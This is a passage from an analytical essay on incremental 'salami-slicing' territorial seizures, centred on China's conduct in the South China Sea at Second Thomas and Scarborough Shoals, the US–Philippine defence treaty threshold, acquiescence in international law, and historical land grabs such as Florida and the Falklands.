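| Coercive | Threatening or imposing punishment | Warning shots, economic punishment, physical interference with ships |
| Use of force | Military violence or direct seizure | The 1988 battle, the occupation of Mischief Reef |

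Chubb puts Mischief Reef in the highest category, even though fisheries officials ran the operation, because he counts seizing a disputed place as force no matter who does it. His classification differs sharply from the story about fishermen's shelters.

Relying on news reports would have distorted the count, because the international media barely covered the 1988 battle but now cover even minor incidents heavily. Chubb therefore drew on Chinese sources written largely for officials, including internal chronologies and the yearbooks of maritime agencies. These sources present China as the victim, so he thinks any assertive Chinese act they record probably happened and was probably intended.

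Chubb found an increase of some kind in all but four years from 1970 to 2015. Ordinary years had about 1.8 cases each, while four periods averaged between 3.0 and 5.1 a year: 1973–75, 1987–89, 1992–95 and 2007 onwards. Coercion accounts for most of the latest change. He found 13 new or intensified coercive acts in the 37 years to 2006 and 19 in the nine years after that. Over a third of all the increases were still in effect when he wrote, so each surge left China with a higher baseline.

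The count is a poor measure of the size of each step, because a new law and a new island can each count as one case. China's island building from 2013 to 2015 was the most visible change in the dispute, yet the average for those years was 5.3 cases a year, hardly different from the average since 2007.

The first three surges seem largely opportunistic. China took the rest of the Paracels, an island group north-west of the Spratlys, in 1974, when South Vietnam was weak and the United States was withdrawing from the region. Before the 1988 battle, Chinese planners judged that neither superpower was likely to intervene. The surge that ended at Mischief Reef followed the collapse of the Soviet Union and cuts to American forces in East Asia.

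The 2007 surge took longer to prepare. China wrote its claims to jurisdiction at sea into domestic law in 1998, created a new patrol agency in 1999 and paid for 13 large patrol ships in 2000. The first ship arrived in late 2004, and regular patrols reached the South China Sea in early 2007. The policy continued after a change of leader. Chubb traces the underlying aim of administering the whole sea area, not just a few islands, back to the 1970s. His evidence suggests that China had one lasting aim and several separate plans, some of which depended on an opportunity arising.

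### A campaign or competing agencies

Linda Jakobson, in *China's unpredictable maritime security actors* (2014), found no evidence that the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, was following a grand strategy to coerce his neighbours. She described local governments, law enforcement agencies, military bodies, resource companies and fishermen, all of whom could gain money or prestige by defending China's claims. Xi's guidelines were so general that they could justify almost any project, and in a nationalistic atmosphere he could not denounce something done in the name of China's rights. On this account, many actors do the slicing, and some of the slices are by-products of their competition for budgets.

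Several specialists disagreed in an exchange collected in the Lowy Institute's *South China Sea* (2015). Bonnie Glaser, an American analyst, argued that China's most assertive moves, such as the land reclamation and the placing of an oil rig in waters disputed with Vietnam, looked well coordinated. She thought China was carefully avoiding force to keep the United States from intervening, and noted that some experts called this "salami-slicing". Michael McDevitt thought that a leader who was purging senior officials for corruption could probably discipline his maritime agencies.

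In her reply, Jakobson accepted that Xi's overall objective was to control the sea, and she expected that a rising and undeterred China would strengthen its position "reef-by-reef and shoal-by-shoal" until its dominance was a fact. But she argued that there was no approved plan setting out, step by step, what each agency should do.

Chubb's evidence supports Glaser's account of the largest steps. The order to occupy Mischief Reef came from above, and China's top leaders approved the seizures of 1988. Jakobson's account is more plausible for the details, such as the 1988 battle, in which the Chinese captain reportedly opened fire without permission. Local lobbying also mattered, but it seems to have succeeded only when it suited Beijing. Hainan province had wanted a new city administration for the disputed islands since 2007, but the central government held the plan back until 2012, then approved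 it in retaliation for a Vietnamese maritime law.

The most revealing evidence may be a central guideline from around 2007 that called for "the unity of maritime rights defense and stability maintenance". Chubb interprets this as advancing China's claims as far as possible without triggering instability. A government that follows such a rule is salami slicing even without a list of reefs, much as Rákosi's party was without a timetable. But the lack of a detailed plan makes the next slice harder for other governments to predict, since it may depend on which agency has a proposal ready.

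Beijing argues that China is the victim of other countries' encroachments, and the argument has some merit. Its rivals had occupied nearly all of the Spratlys' 15 natural islands and rocks by the end of the 1970s, when China had none. Chubb also finds signs that Beijing thought its position was weakening before the 2007 surge, partly because Vietnam was developing oil and gas with foreign companies inside the nine-dash line. On this view, China was catching up with countries that had started salami slicing earlier. But most of the new occupations that might have provoked China in the 1980s took place in 1988, after it had moved in. Chubb sees little reason to think that China would have stayed away if the others had shown more restraint.

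### Vietnam's islands and Antelope Reef

Other claimants are still building too, and Vietnam is building very quickly. AMTI's *Keeping Score*, which uses satellite images up to late April 2026, puts Vietnam's artificial land in the Spratlys at about 2,771 acres, including 534 acres added over the previous year. China's total is about 5,460 acres, but that includes the Paracels. Vietnam's dredging and landfill have destroyed roughly 4,120 acres of reef, and China's roughly 6,224. Vietnam now has 15 harbours in the Spratlys, 11 of them built since 2021. Vietnam's building could be salami slicing, or it could be the kind of response that Maass recommends, in which a state that can't undo its rival's gains makes some of its own elsewhere.

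Vietnam had been catching up with China until October 2025, when China began major dredging at Antelope Reef, then one of its smallest outposts in the Paracels. *China builds up Antelope Reef as new regional power base* calls this China's first significant island building in the South China Sea since 2017. AMTI's *Antelope Reef Could Now Be the Largest Island* reports about 1,490 acres of new land there, almost as much as at Mischief Reef. Vietnam protested in March 2026.

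By August the barges and dredgers had left and the first phase was complete, according to AsiaOne's *China completes first stage of work at disputed South China Sea reef* (2026). Analysts told Reuters that the island would form part of China's largest military base in the area. In October, The Straits Times' *Chinese work gathering pace on Antelope Reef in South China Sea* (2026) reported gravel and concrete work on a runway that should be finished by mid-2027. On 18 November, CNA's *Beijing bolsters South China Sea push with new island runway* (2026) reported that the runway was nearly 3 kilometres long.

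Bautista (2026) argues in *China is Remaking the South China Sea With a Return to Island-Building* that the new outpost will create no legal rights but will shape control over the disputed waters. China had little need to proceed in small steps, because it has controlled all of the Paracels since 1974 and no other country had forces there that might have interfered. It made most of the new land in about six months.

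## Second Thomas Shoal, Scarborough Shoal and the threshold in a defence treaty

China had nobody to push aside at Antelope Reef, but at two reefs closer to the Philippines it has to contend with Filipino sailors and fishermen. The Philippine navy deliberately grounded a landing ship, the BRP Sierra Madre, on Second Thomas Shoal in the Spratlys in 1999, and has kept sailors on the rusting ship ever since. Scarborough Shoal, a triangular reef around a lagoon farther north, lies about 124 nautical miles off the Philippine coast and has long been a fishing ground for Filipinos. The Philippines is much weaker than China at sea, but it has a defence treaty with the United States, so China has to judge how much it can do at either shoal before the Americans become involved.

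### What the treaty covers

In Article IV of the *Mutual Defense Treaty* (1951) between the United States and the Philippines, each country declares that if the other suffers an "armed attack" in the Pacific area, it "would act to meet the common dangers in accordance with its constitutional processes". This commits each country to act, but not necessarily to fight. Article V covers attacks on either country's home territory, on islands under its jurisdiction in the Pacific, and on its armed forces, public vessels or aircraft there. Neither article defines "armed attack".

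Washington has since clarified where the promise applies and whom it protects. In March 2019 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said in Manila that the South China Sea is part of the Pacific. The Obama administration had never said so publicly, according to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative. *The United States and the Republic of the Philippines Bilateral Defense Guidelines* (2023), which the two defence departments agreed in May of that year, added that the promise covers both countries' coast guards "anywhere in the South China Sea". This was useful because coast guard ships apply most of the pressure at the shoals. But the guidelines create no legal obligations, and the two countries can change them at any time.

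How violent an act must be to trigger the treaty is still undecided. RANE's *Clarified U.S. Defense Commitments Rock the Boat in the South China Sea* (2023) pointed this out two days after the guidelines appeared. The allies agreed only to consult each other about what would be relevant to this question. International law doesn't settle it either. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, distinguished armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from lesser ones such as a "mere frontier incident". Schelling's drunken soldiers would fall among the lesser uses, but the court gave no way to judge the cases in between.

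President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines partly filled the gap on 31 May 2024, when someone at a defence conference in Singapore asked him what would happen if an incident killed a Filipino serviceman. According to the transcript, *Question and Answer Session at the 21st IISS Shangri-La Dialogue*, he replied that the killing of any Filipino citizen by a wilful act would be "very, very close to what we define as an act of war". Palawan Daily News quotes him as saying it would "almost certainly" be a red line. According to BenarNews' *Marcos condemns Beijing's 'assertive' moves in the South China Sea*, he also believed that the country's treaty partners "hold that same standard", but this was his own account of Washington's position.

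A death is in some ways a sensible threshold, because everyone can see whether it has happened and it can't happen by degrees. The threshold also makes slicing dangerous, because crews who ram boats and fire water cannon don't fully control whether anyone dies. In August 2025 a Chinese navy ship and a Chinese coast guard ship collided near Scarborough Shoal while chasing a Philippine vessel.

But naming a death as the red line also suggests that injuries do not cross it. And if a sailor drowned after a collision, China could say the death was an accident and therefore not "wilful", the same excuse that Schelling's probing governments use.

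### The clash of June 2024

The first serious test came 17 days after Marcos spoke. On 17 June 2024, Philippine sailors in inflatable boats were taking supplies to the Sierra Madre when Chinese coast guards in small craft surrounded, rammed and boarded them. The Chinese crews, carrying knives and axes, slashed the hulls, smashed equipment and took several rifles that the sailors had kept in cases. One Filipino sailor lost a thumb, but nobody fired a shot or died.

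Philippine officials publicly disagreed about what to call the incident. Four days after it, the executive secretary, Lucas Bersamin, said it was probably a misunderstanding or an accident. On 24 June the defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, contradicted him and called it an aggressive and illegal use of force. Marcos then said China's actions were deliberate and illegal but not an armed attack, because nobody had fired or pointed a gun. China said the Philippine boats had intruded and its officers had enforced the law with restraint. The United States condemned China's conduct and repeated that the treaty covers Philippine vessels, but did not say that an armed attack under the treaty had occurred.

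Marcos's reason is a little odd, because men with axes are armed in ordinary speech, and Article V includes a navy's boats among its targets. His test also changed, from whether somebody died in May to whether anybody used a gun in June. In Schelling's story the child keeps changing the measure, but here the responder changed it to avoid having to act.

Manila had good reasons not to invoke the treaty. In Maass's terms, the loss from this one slice (i) was a sailor's thumb, some rifles and a supply delivery, while the harm from retaliating (r) included a possible war with China. The United States might also have refused to help. China would then have learned that the real threshold was higher than it had feared, and could have used that knowledge in every later slice. As long as nobody invokes the treaty, China has to allow for the possibility that the United States would honour it.

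The threshold may still have restrained China somewhat. The Chinese crews brought blades and did not use guns, as one would expect if they had orders to stay under a limit. But both sides also learned that China could board navy boats, disarm their crews and maim a sailor without triggering the treaty, which a Chinese planner could not have been sure of before June 2024.

### Deliveries with and without permission

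On 21 July 2024 the two governments announced a "provisional" arrangement for supplying the ship, and it worked for two years. *Philippines Says China Blocked Sea Mission, First Since 2024* (Venzon, 2026) reports a Philippine official's count of 15 missions without an incident up to August 2026. This was a large improvement for the sailors on board, and it is the best argument for how Marcos handled the clash.

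China and the Philippines didn't publish the text of their arrangement, and they described it differently from the start. China said Manila had agreed to give notice before each delivery and to let Chinese officers verify the cargo on the spot. Manila denied both. The disagreement mattered little while supplies were getting through, but it let China treat every successful delivery as one it had allowed.

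The calm ended in the summer of 2026. On 20 July a Chinese inflatable boat carrying eight people approached the Sierra Madre and circled while they took pictures, according to ABC News' *Philippines condemns Chinese coast guard for injuring Filipino sailor* (2026). Filipino sailors went out in two rubber boats to ask them to back away. The Philippine military said the Chinese then hit one sailor on the head with a wooden baton. China says the Filipinos rammed the Chinese boat and attacked its crew with oars and long sticks, according to Chen's *China lodges protest with Philippines after latest Second Thomas Shoal clash* (2026).

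The response stayed diplomatic. Each government summoned the other's ambassador, which Ynet's *Chinese coast guard hits Philippine sailor in South China Sea clash* (2026) describes as relatively rare. Marcos had last summoned China's ambassador in 2023, after a Chinese ship pointed a laser at a Philippine one. China also announced that it had allowed the Philippines to evacuate the injured man on humanitarian grounds, which presented the evacuation as happening with Chinese consent.

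Then, on 24 September, Chinese ships stopped a supply mission. The Philippine coast guard complained of dangerous manoeuvres at close range. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, mentioned only tracking and verbal warnings, and said the Philippine ship then withdrew. *China Coast Guard thwarts Philippine illegal resupply attempt around Ren'ai Jiao* (Fan, 2026), which uses the Chinese name for the shoal, cites unnamed experts who say a delivery needs advance notice and China's permission. It also cites Philippine media reports that the interception took place about 60 nautical miles from the shoal, whereas the 2024 fight was close to the grounded ship.

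A delivery went through on 21 October. Global Times' *China permits, monitors Philippine resupply to illegally grounded vessel at Ren'ai Jiao* (2026) reports that the Chinese coast guard said it had approved this one, checked the vessel and watched the whole process. If this becomes the usual pattern, the Philippines will keep its outpost but will be asking China for permission to feed its own sailors. It would be hard to say exactly when this changed, because a refused delivery followed by an approved one looks much like a settled dispute.

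China also benefits from delay. The hull is rusting, and if the garrison receives food but no building materials, it will eventually have nowhere to live. China can wait, like Schelling's landlord after he has turned off the water, while the Philippines has to keep sending boats.

China can fairly reply that the Sierra Madre is itself a slice. The Philippines put a warship on a disputed reef without China's agreement, left it there and dared China to remove it, so the grounding was a fait accompli in Maass's sense. China also says that Manila once promised to tow the ship away, which Manila denies. The grounding was a clever move for a weak navy because the ship is a public vessel with armed forces on board, and a direct assault on it would be very hard to describe as anything but an armed attack. China has left the ship alone for 27 years and has instead targeted the small boats that supply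 it.

### Scarborough Shoal since 2012

The Philippines has no grounded ship at Scarborough Shoal, and it lost control of the shoal in about two months. In April 2012 a Philippine navy crew found Chinese fishermen there with giant clams and coral and tried to arrest them, but two Chinese patrol ships blocked the crew. Beijing said it was protecting its fishermen in its own waters. Both sides kept ships at the shoal until June, when the Philippine vessels left. Manila believed that American diplomats had arranged for both sides to leave, but the Chinese ships stayed, and Beijing has denied any such deal. The Philippines responded by taking China to arbitration, but from then on the Chinese coast guard decided who could enter the shoal.

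It has used that power unevenly. The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* explains that Filipino fishermen's access has varied with Chinese policy, and that a line of buoys across the lagoon's only entrance has come and gone. China has presented this as ordinary policing. In September 2023 the Philippine coast guard cut one floating barrier loose, and no fight followed. Such a barrier is easy to remove but also easy to put back, and even in years when the fishermen can enter, they do so on Chinese terms.

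China's next step was to declare baselines around Scarborough Shoal on 10 November 2024. Baselines are the lines from which a state measures its territorial sea, and the term is unrelated to the shifting baseline of salami slicing. Beijing called the declaration a lawful way to strengthen its management of the area. It was also a reprisal, since Marcos had signed laws defining the Philippines' own maritime zones two days earlier. Manila protested and summoned the Chinese ambassador. The declaration moved no ships, but China's coast guard could now cite an official line when it described any Philippine vessel inside the zone as an intruder in its territorial sea.

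In September 2025 China approved a national nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal, saying it would protect the reef's ecosystem. Manila objected, and its national security adviser at the time, Eduardo Año, called the reserve a "clear pretext toward eventual occupation" (Taipei Times, *Philippines protests over Chinese naval activities*, 2026). Six days after the approval, Chinese ships fired water cannon at Philippine vessels near the shoal and injured one person, according to the Philippine account in AsiaOne's *Timeline* (2026).

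Running a reserve means surveying the coral, taking measurements and keeping people out, and each task is a reason to put something else there. Two Chinese buoys appeared in October 2025. By June 2026 the Philippines had counted eight buoys, antennas and other structures around the reef. China had previously kept hardly anything fixed there apart from the barrier.

The largest was a floating platform in the lagoon, six metres by six, which the Philippines found on 25 May 2026. Philippine pilots saw six people on it and what looked like an antenna. Manila lodged several diplomatic complaints and a formal protest, and the head of the armed forces, Romeo Brawner, promised not to let a small structure grow into an artificial island again. Beijing answered that it had "indisputable sovereignty" and could do research there, according to ABC News' *Philippines protests China's floating 'structure'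 on disputed South China Sea shoal* (2026). It also banned Teodoro and his family from visiting China. The Chinese embassy eventually described the platform as a "temporary research facility" collecting data on the ecosystem. The platform was gone on 17 June.

The protests may have helped get the platform removed, but it had appeared at the end of an expedition by a Chinese survey ship, so China may always have planned to remove it after a few weeks. *Occupational Risk?* (Sato, 2026), which analyses ship-tracking data, reports that the buoys and several newer objects stayed behind. The platform also set a precedent for any later one, and if China wanted to learn how Manila would react to a crewed platform, it lost very little by finding out.

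The less conspicuous change was in the number of ships. Sato counts ship-days, so that one coast guard vessel present for one day adds one. Dividing her totals by the length of each period gives a rough idea of how many Chinese coast guard ships were there on an average day:

| Period | Chinese coast guard ship-days | Average ships per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 516 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 1,099 | 3.0 |
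| January to June 2026 | 933 | 5.2 |

Philippine government ships averaged 43 ship-days a month in the first half of 2026, or about 1.4 ships a day. This was 43 percent more than a year earlier, but the gap with China still widened. The Chinese ships often coordinated to cover every approach within about 30 nautical miles, while six to eight nominally civilian maritime militia vessels kept watch closer in. Sato found no comparable coast guard presence anywhere in the South China Sea since regular tracking began in 2019. A government is unlikely to threaten war over one more ship when it has already tolerated the previous ones.

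Sato also observes that China did all this without crossing the "traditional red lines" at Scarborough, which are building a permanent structure and reclaiming land. This is some evidence that red lines can work. China dredged seven reefs in the Spratlys into islands, but it has not done the same in fourteen years of controlling Scarborough, although a base so close to Luzon, the main Philippine island, would be very useful. American officials reportedly warned Beijing against reclaiming land there in 2016. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much the warning mattered, but reclamation takes months of dredging and is visible by satellite, so that line is at least difficult to cross by accident.

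It is unclear whether a floating platform crosses such a line. It is a structure, but it isn't built on the reef, and its owner can call it temporary. Manila tried to close this gap by widening its line. On 16 June a military spokesman, Xerxes Trinidad, said that the armed forces were "not allowing any structure there" (Robles, 2026). The platform had then been in the lagoon for about three weeks, so the military, like the parents on the river bank, had announced a stricter rule than the one it was enforcing. When Robles asked what the military would do about a permanent structure, Trinidad called the question speculative.

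### Why Manila protests every step

The Philippines protests mainly for a legal reason, even when it has little hope of changing anything. If a state openly acts as the owner of a place and a rival claimant says nothing, a court may later treat the silence as consent, which lawyers call acquiescence.

The ICJ's ruling on Pedra Branca (2008) shows that a state can lose territory by staying silent. The granite islet, about 137 metres long, lies at the eastern end of the Singapore Strait and has a lighthouse that the British built in the nineteenth century. The court found that it had originally belonged to Johor, which is now part of Malaysia. In 1953 an official in Singapore wrote to ask about the islet's status, and Johor's acting state secretary replied that Johor did not claim ownership.

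Over the following decades Singapore investigated shipwrecks around the islet and controlled who could visit it, including Malaysian officials. Malaysia didn't object, and for years its own maps marked the islet as Singapore's. The judges held, by twelve votes to four, that sovereignty had passed to Singapore by 1980 without any seizure. Malaysia kept the neighbouring Middle Rocks, which the letter and most of Singapore's conduct did not cover.

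The court held that silence counts only when the other side's conduct calls for an answer, and that the evidence that sovereignty has passed must leave no doubt. A government that objects regularly is therefore fairly safe. A written disclaimer, followed by 27 years of conduct consistent with it, undermined Malaysia's claim.

A second rule favours the defender. Judges give little weight to what either state does after the "critical date" on which the dispute took shape, because from then on either could act just to improve its case. They make an exception for acts that continue earlier ones and aren't meant to strengthen the state's legal position. For Pedra Branca, the critical date was 14 February 1980, when Singapore protested against a new Malaysian map that claimed the islet.

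If a court set the critical date for Scarborough Shoal at 2012 or earlier, the coastal baselines, the reserve, the buoys and the platform would do almost nothing for China's title. Manila would still have reason to protest against them, and a diplomatic note takes little effort. No court has chosen a date, and none can rule on who owns the shoal unless China agrees. A state can also give up a claim after the critical date by accepting the other state's claim, and a government that protested against seven buoys and ignored the eighth would invite questions about the eighth.

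The rules matter more at Scarborough than at Second Thomas Shoal. Second Thomas is under water at high tide, so no state can acquire it just by occupying it, and the 2016 tribunal placed it in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. Scarborough has a few rocks that stay above water at high tide, and the tribunal did not decide who owns them. China could in principle gain title to them, and a record of uncontested administration would help its claim.

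Protests therefore preserve the legal baseline even as the situation at sea changes. They don't help Filipino fishermen today, because they don't reduce the number of coast guard ships. But they allow Manila to say in a courtroom or a negotiation decades from now that it never agreed to the change. Manila may never get to make that argument, but without the protests it would have no chance to.

### Filming the clashes

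Since 2023 the Philippines has also publicised Chinese conduct by taking journalists on coast guard patrols and releasing videos of blockades, collisions and water cannon. This policy, often called "assertive transparency", mainly informs Filipino voters and foreign governments. It isn't detection in the usual sense, because the Philippine government already knows about the slices.

In Maass's terms, publicity is most clearly useful for keeping expectations of further loss (x) high. When China described the objects at Scarborough as normal activities, the coast guard's spokesman, Jay Tarriela, publicly compared them to the fishermen's shelters on Mischief Reef. Video also makes a denial harder to sustain. Bersamin's suggestion that the clash of June 2024 was an accident didn't last long after Filipinos watched footage of men with axes attacking their sailors.

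Whether publicity restrains China is much less certain. It seems better at winning sympathy and coast guard funding than at getting Chinese vessels to leave. Chinese coast guard ship-days at Scarborough have more than doubled since 2024, which suggests that embarrassment isn't a strong deterrent, though they might have risen faster without the cameras. Chubb's finding that China's moves at sea often result from decisions made years earlier also suggests that bad publicity wouldn't change them quickly. The two most hopeful episodes, the supply arrangement of 2024 and the removal of the platform, both followed heavy publicity. But the progress on the supply arrangement came in confidential talks, which are harder for a government whose voters have just watched the video.

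Wu Shicun, the founding president of China's National Institute for South China Sea Studies, thinks the Philippines seeks confrontations with China to win sympathy and bigger budgets. In *Wu Shicun on why Beijing will not rule out Scarborough Shoal construction* (Chen, 2026), he argues that since 2023 the Philippines has deliberately entered the waters around Second Thomas Shoal to provoke China into intercepting its vessels or using water cannon. He says journalists on board then turn the scenes into short, viral videos with China as the bully and the Philippines as the victim, and the coast guard uses them to get more money from the Philippine Congress.

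Some of this is plausible. Philippine crews set out expecting to meet Chinese ships, and the agency that brings cameras wants footage. Viewers see the water cannon but not the hours of radio warnings before it. More Philippine patrols also mean more encounters, and Sato counted 112 days in the first half of 2026 on which the two sides' government ships interacted near Scarborough.

However, this explanation of the dispute gets the order of events wrong. The Philippines was supplying the Sierra Madre long before 2023, and the sailors need food whether or not anyone films the delivery. A crew doesn't cause a blockade by expecting one. China also films. The Chinese boat that approached the ship in July 2026 was taking video before the fight began, and three days later *Global Times* had footage from Scarborough Shoal for *The Philippines' latest provocation off China's Huangyan Dao flops again*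 (Fan and Shen, 2026), which blames a fuel leak on a clumsy Philippine attempt to supply fishing boats.

Manila sometimes has to deny publicly that an incident took place. On 29 November 2026 China's military and coast guard announced combat-readiness and law-enforcement patrols around Scarborough Shoal, and the military said it had intensified its patrols since the beginning of the month. The Philippine armed forces' spokesman on the dispute, Roy Vincent Trinidad, replied the next day that Chinese ships had been in the area but that his forces had seen no exercise or coordinated patrol (Villamente, 2026, *Philippines Rejects China's Claims of Scarborough Shoal Patrols as Disinformation*). He accused Beijing of trying to create an illusion of "effective control". The denial mattered because a patrol that China announces and nobody disputes could later become evidence that China governs the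 shoal, even if the patrol never took place.

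## How small seizures of territory have fared since 1918

China's gains at sea are famous partly because China got away with them. Judging how often small seizures work requires a list that also includes obscure cases and failures. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, has compiled data on seizures of territory since 1918.

### What counts as a land grab

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, gives the example of an armed robber who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over (coercion), or snatch it and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back (a fait accompli). Altman applies the same division to states. Iraq used brute force against Kuwait in 1990, Germany coerced Czechoslovakia into ceding the Sudetenland in 1938,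 and Russia took Crimea by fait accompli in 2014.

In his data, a land grab is an attempt to conquer a small part of another state. "Small" is relative, since Crimea counts and about two million people lived there. Not every land grab is a slice, because a state may want only one valley.

Between 1918 and 2016, 112 land grabs took territory, while only 13 publicly declared threats led to a cession, according to PoliSciData's summary of a 2017 article by Altman. These counts don't show that grabbing works better than threatening, because they leave out the grabs and threats that failed. They also exclude threats made in private and give little information about how long the new owners kept the land. They do show that a government worried about losing land should prepare for a sudden seizure at least as carefully as for an ultimatum.

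Altman's newer book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). That figure includes failed attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the count of successful conquests through 2016. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but small seizures have continued. Before 1945, a state that wanted territory often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now it more often takes a small area first and then tries to avoid a war.

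Many scholars explain the decline of conquest by a norm that states should respect each other's borders. Altman's article *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) disputes this. Seizures of small territories with few inhabitants and no garrison have not declined, so he thinks the real constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war. If he is right, governments have learned which seizures other states will tolerate and have limited their ambitions to those.

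### How often a seizure led to war

Islands have been fairly safe to seize. In 2018 Altman counted 36 "island grabs" since 1918, or 28 without duplicates. Only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 led to a war, and no third country fired a shot to defend any of the victims.

One war in 28 is about 4 percent, but a government shouldn't treat that as the risk of seizing any given island. The states in the data mostly picked their targets carefully, and the figure would probably be much higher if they had picked at random. The record on third countries has the same problem. China might see it as a reason to doubt America's promise to the Philippines, but if that promise has kept China from storming an island with Filipino troops on it, the 36 cases don't include that success.

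Seizures on land can also be dangerous. By 2018, nuclear powers had fought each other twice, both times over small disputed places. China and the Soviet Union fought at Zhenbao Island, in a border river, in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999. The Dickey Center reports Altman's finding that miscalculated faits accomplis caused many of the wars since 1945. This is compatible with the peaceful record of island grabs, because most seizures can pass without a war even if many wars begin with a seizure.

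### Grey areas in red lines

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger who wants to take something and a defender who draws red lines to prevent it. The challenger looks for weak places in those lines, where it can take as much as possible without openly firing on the other side. Altman calls this "a game of finding ways to advance without attacking".

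The disputes in the South China Sea offer several examples of weak lines. The American treaty with the Philippines is imprecise because it doesn't define an armed attack. A ban on building or reclaiming land at Scarborough Shoal is incomplete if it doesn't mention floating platforms. It can also be hard to verify that a line has been crossed, as when soldiers wear no insignia and their government denies they are its own. A line can also be arbitrary, with nothing to distinguish the last permitted step from the first forbidden one, like the depth at which wading becomes swimming.

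Altman tested the idea by counting land grabs in two kinds of geographic grey area: islands lying awkwardly between two countries' main territories, and borders whose position is unclear. He found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted one or the other, and that these grabs were more likely than others to gain land without provoking a war.

The two-thirds figure is more striking if ambiguous places are rare. If they make up a tenth of the places a state might seize, an ambiguous place is 18 times as likely to be seized as a clear one. If they make up half, it is only twice as likely. Governments can also create ambiguity. A state that wants a piece of land has good reason to start disputing the border years before it seizes the land, so the ambiguity may sometimes result from the desire for the land.

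Altman used the Berlin blockade as one of his case studies. In June 1948 the Soviet Union stopped road, rail and canal traffic to the western half of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The Western powers had a written agreement on air corridors to the city but nothing as firm for the roads and railways, so the Soviets had challenged them where their position was weaker. The Soviets could maintain the blockade without firing at anyone, but the Americans and British might have had to shoot first to reopen the roads by force.

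The Western Allies flew supplies into West Berlin instead. The Soviet Union then faced the same problem, since it could hardly stop an aircraft without shooting it down, and it lifted the blockade in May 1949. So a defender can also advance without attacking, though the airlift took almost a year and a huge fleet of aircraft.

Cuba in 1962 was his other case. On 4 September, President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against putting offensive missiles or organised combat troops in Cuba. His demands were fairly clear, but he threatened only vaguely that "the gravest issues would arise" if Moscow ignored them. Moscow insisted that its weapons were defensive and shipped the missiles in secret, so the warning had no effect until an American spy plane photographed the launch sites in October.

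Kennedy then blockaded the island, so Soviet ships had to turn back or risk a fight. The Soviets removed the missiles and eventually most of their roughly 41,000 troops, though the troops left more because Moscow had fallen out with the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, than because of American threats. A broken red line can therefore still be useful for a short time. While the violator fears retaliation, the responder can offer to hold back in return for a concession, which can be less than it originally demanded.

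### Florida, 1810 to 1819

Spain owned Florida when James Madison became president of the United States in 1809. *Salami Tactics* describes how Madison and his successor, James Monroe, took it in pieces, a century before Altman's data begin:

| Date | Place taken | Who took it | What Washington did or argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1810 | Baton Rouge | Local rebels, after a visit from an American agent | Annexed the district, citing a crisis of order |
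| March 1812 | Fernandina and Amelia Island | 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, gathered by another agent | Disowned the agent but delayed giving the land back |
| April 1813 | Mobile | American forces | Congress had authorised it |
| December 1817 | Amelia Island again | American troops, who drove out privateers | Argued that Spain could not keep order |
| Spring 1818 | St Marks and Pensacola | General Andrew Jackson, with more than 1,000 men | Blamed Jackson, then argued self-defence |

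The United States used few resources to seize Spanish territory in Florida. It began by sending one man to tell the settlers of West Florida that they would be welcome in the Union if they broke with Spain. The Spanish garrisons at Mobile, St Marks and Pensacola all surrendered without a fight. A war could have ruined Spain, which was already losing its South American colonies to rebels. In October 1818 the European powers agreed not to help Spain, and two months later the American secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, threatened to recognise the rebel republics.

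Deniability also helped. Monroe criticised Jackson strongly enough to convince the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, that the general had acted on his own. Adams still used the captured forts to press Onís, warning him that without a quick settlement Spain "would not have the possession of Florida to give us". In 1819 Spain signed a treaty ceding Florida, and the United States agreed to pay up to $5 million in private claims against Spain.

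By Altman's definitions, this last step looks more like coercion than a fait accompli. But the threat was believable because the United States had already taken most of the forts. Counting each transfer of land under only one method would leave out how the earlier seizures made the threat work.

Spain most wanted the treaty to set a firm border, so that this slice would be the last. It got one, and the United States gave up its claim to Texas. Six years later, after Mexico had won its independence from Spain, Adams told the American minister there to raise the idea of moving the border. The United States annexed Texas in 1845. This history fits Fearon's doubt about whether a slicer can credibly promise to stop very well.

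It is less clear that the Americans went slowly to stay below Spain's response threshold. Spain was so weak that Jackson took nearly all of its remaining forts in a few weeks. Madison disowned his agent in 1812 when Britain protested, and senators from outside the South narrowly blocked a Southern plan to seize all of Florida during the war with Britain. At least in the early years, then, Madison may have kept his seizures small because of Britain and his own Congress.

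### The Falklands, 1982

Argentina's seizure of the Falklands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, is the standard example of a slice that was too large. Argentina had previously got away with a much smaller one. In 1976 it set up a base on Southern Thule, a remote, uninhabited island that Britain governed from the Falklands. Britain discovered the base and protested, but didn't remove it. In 1981 Britain announced that it would withdraw its naval patrol ship from the region, which suggested that it didn't care very much about the area.

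On 2 April 1982, Argentina's military government landed troops at Stanley, the capital of the Falklands. They overpowered a small force of British marines without killing any of them. Britain still responded with force, though the junta may have thought that avoiding British deaths would keep the seizure below the threshold for that. A British fleet retook the islands by 14 June, and about 900 people died in the war. Britain then also removed the Argentine base on Southern Thule.

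The two seizures differed in the features that *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* associates with the risk of war. Southern Thule was uninhabited and unguarded, while the Falklands had a garrison and about 1,800 inhabitants who wanted to remain British. Argentina could reasonably infer from the first case that Britain would tolerate the loss of an empty island, but it could infer little about an inhabited one. The outcome also shows that, unlike in the ten-slice illustration, retaliation can sometimes recover earlier slices, so a slicer who misjudges the threshold may lose more than its latest gain.

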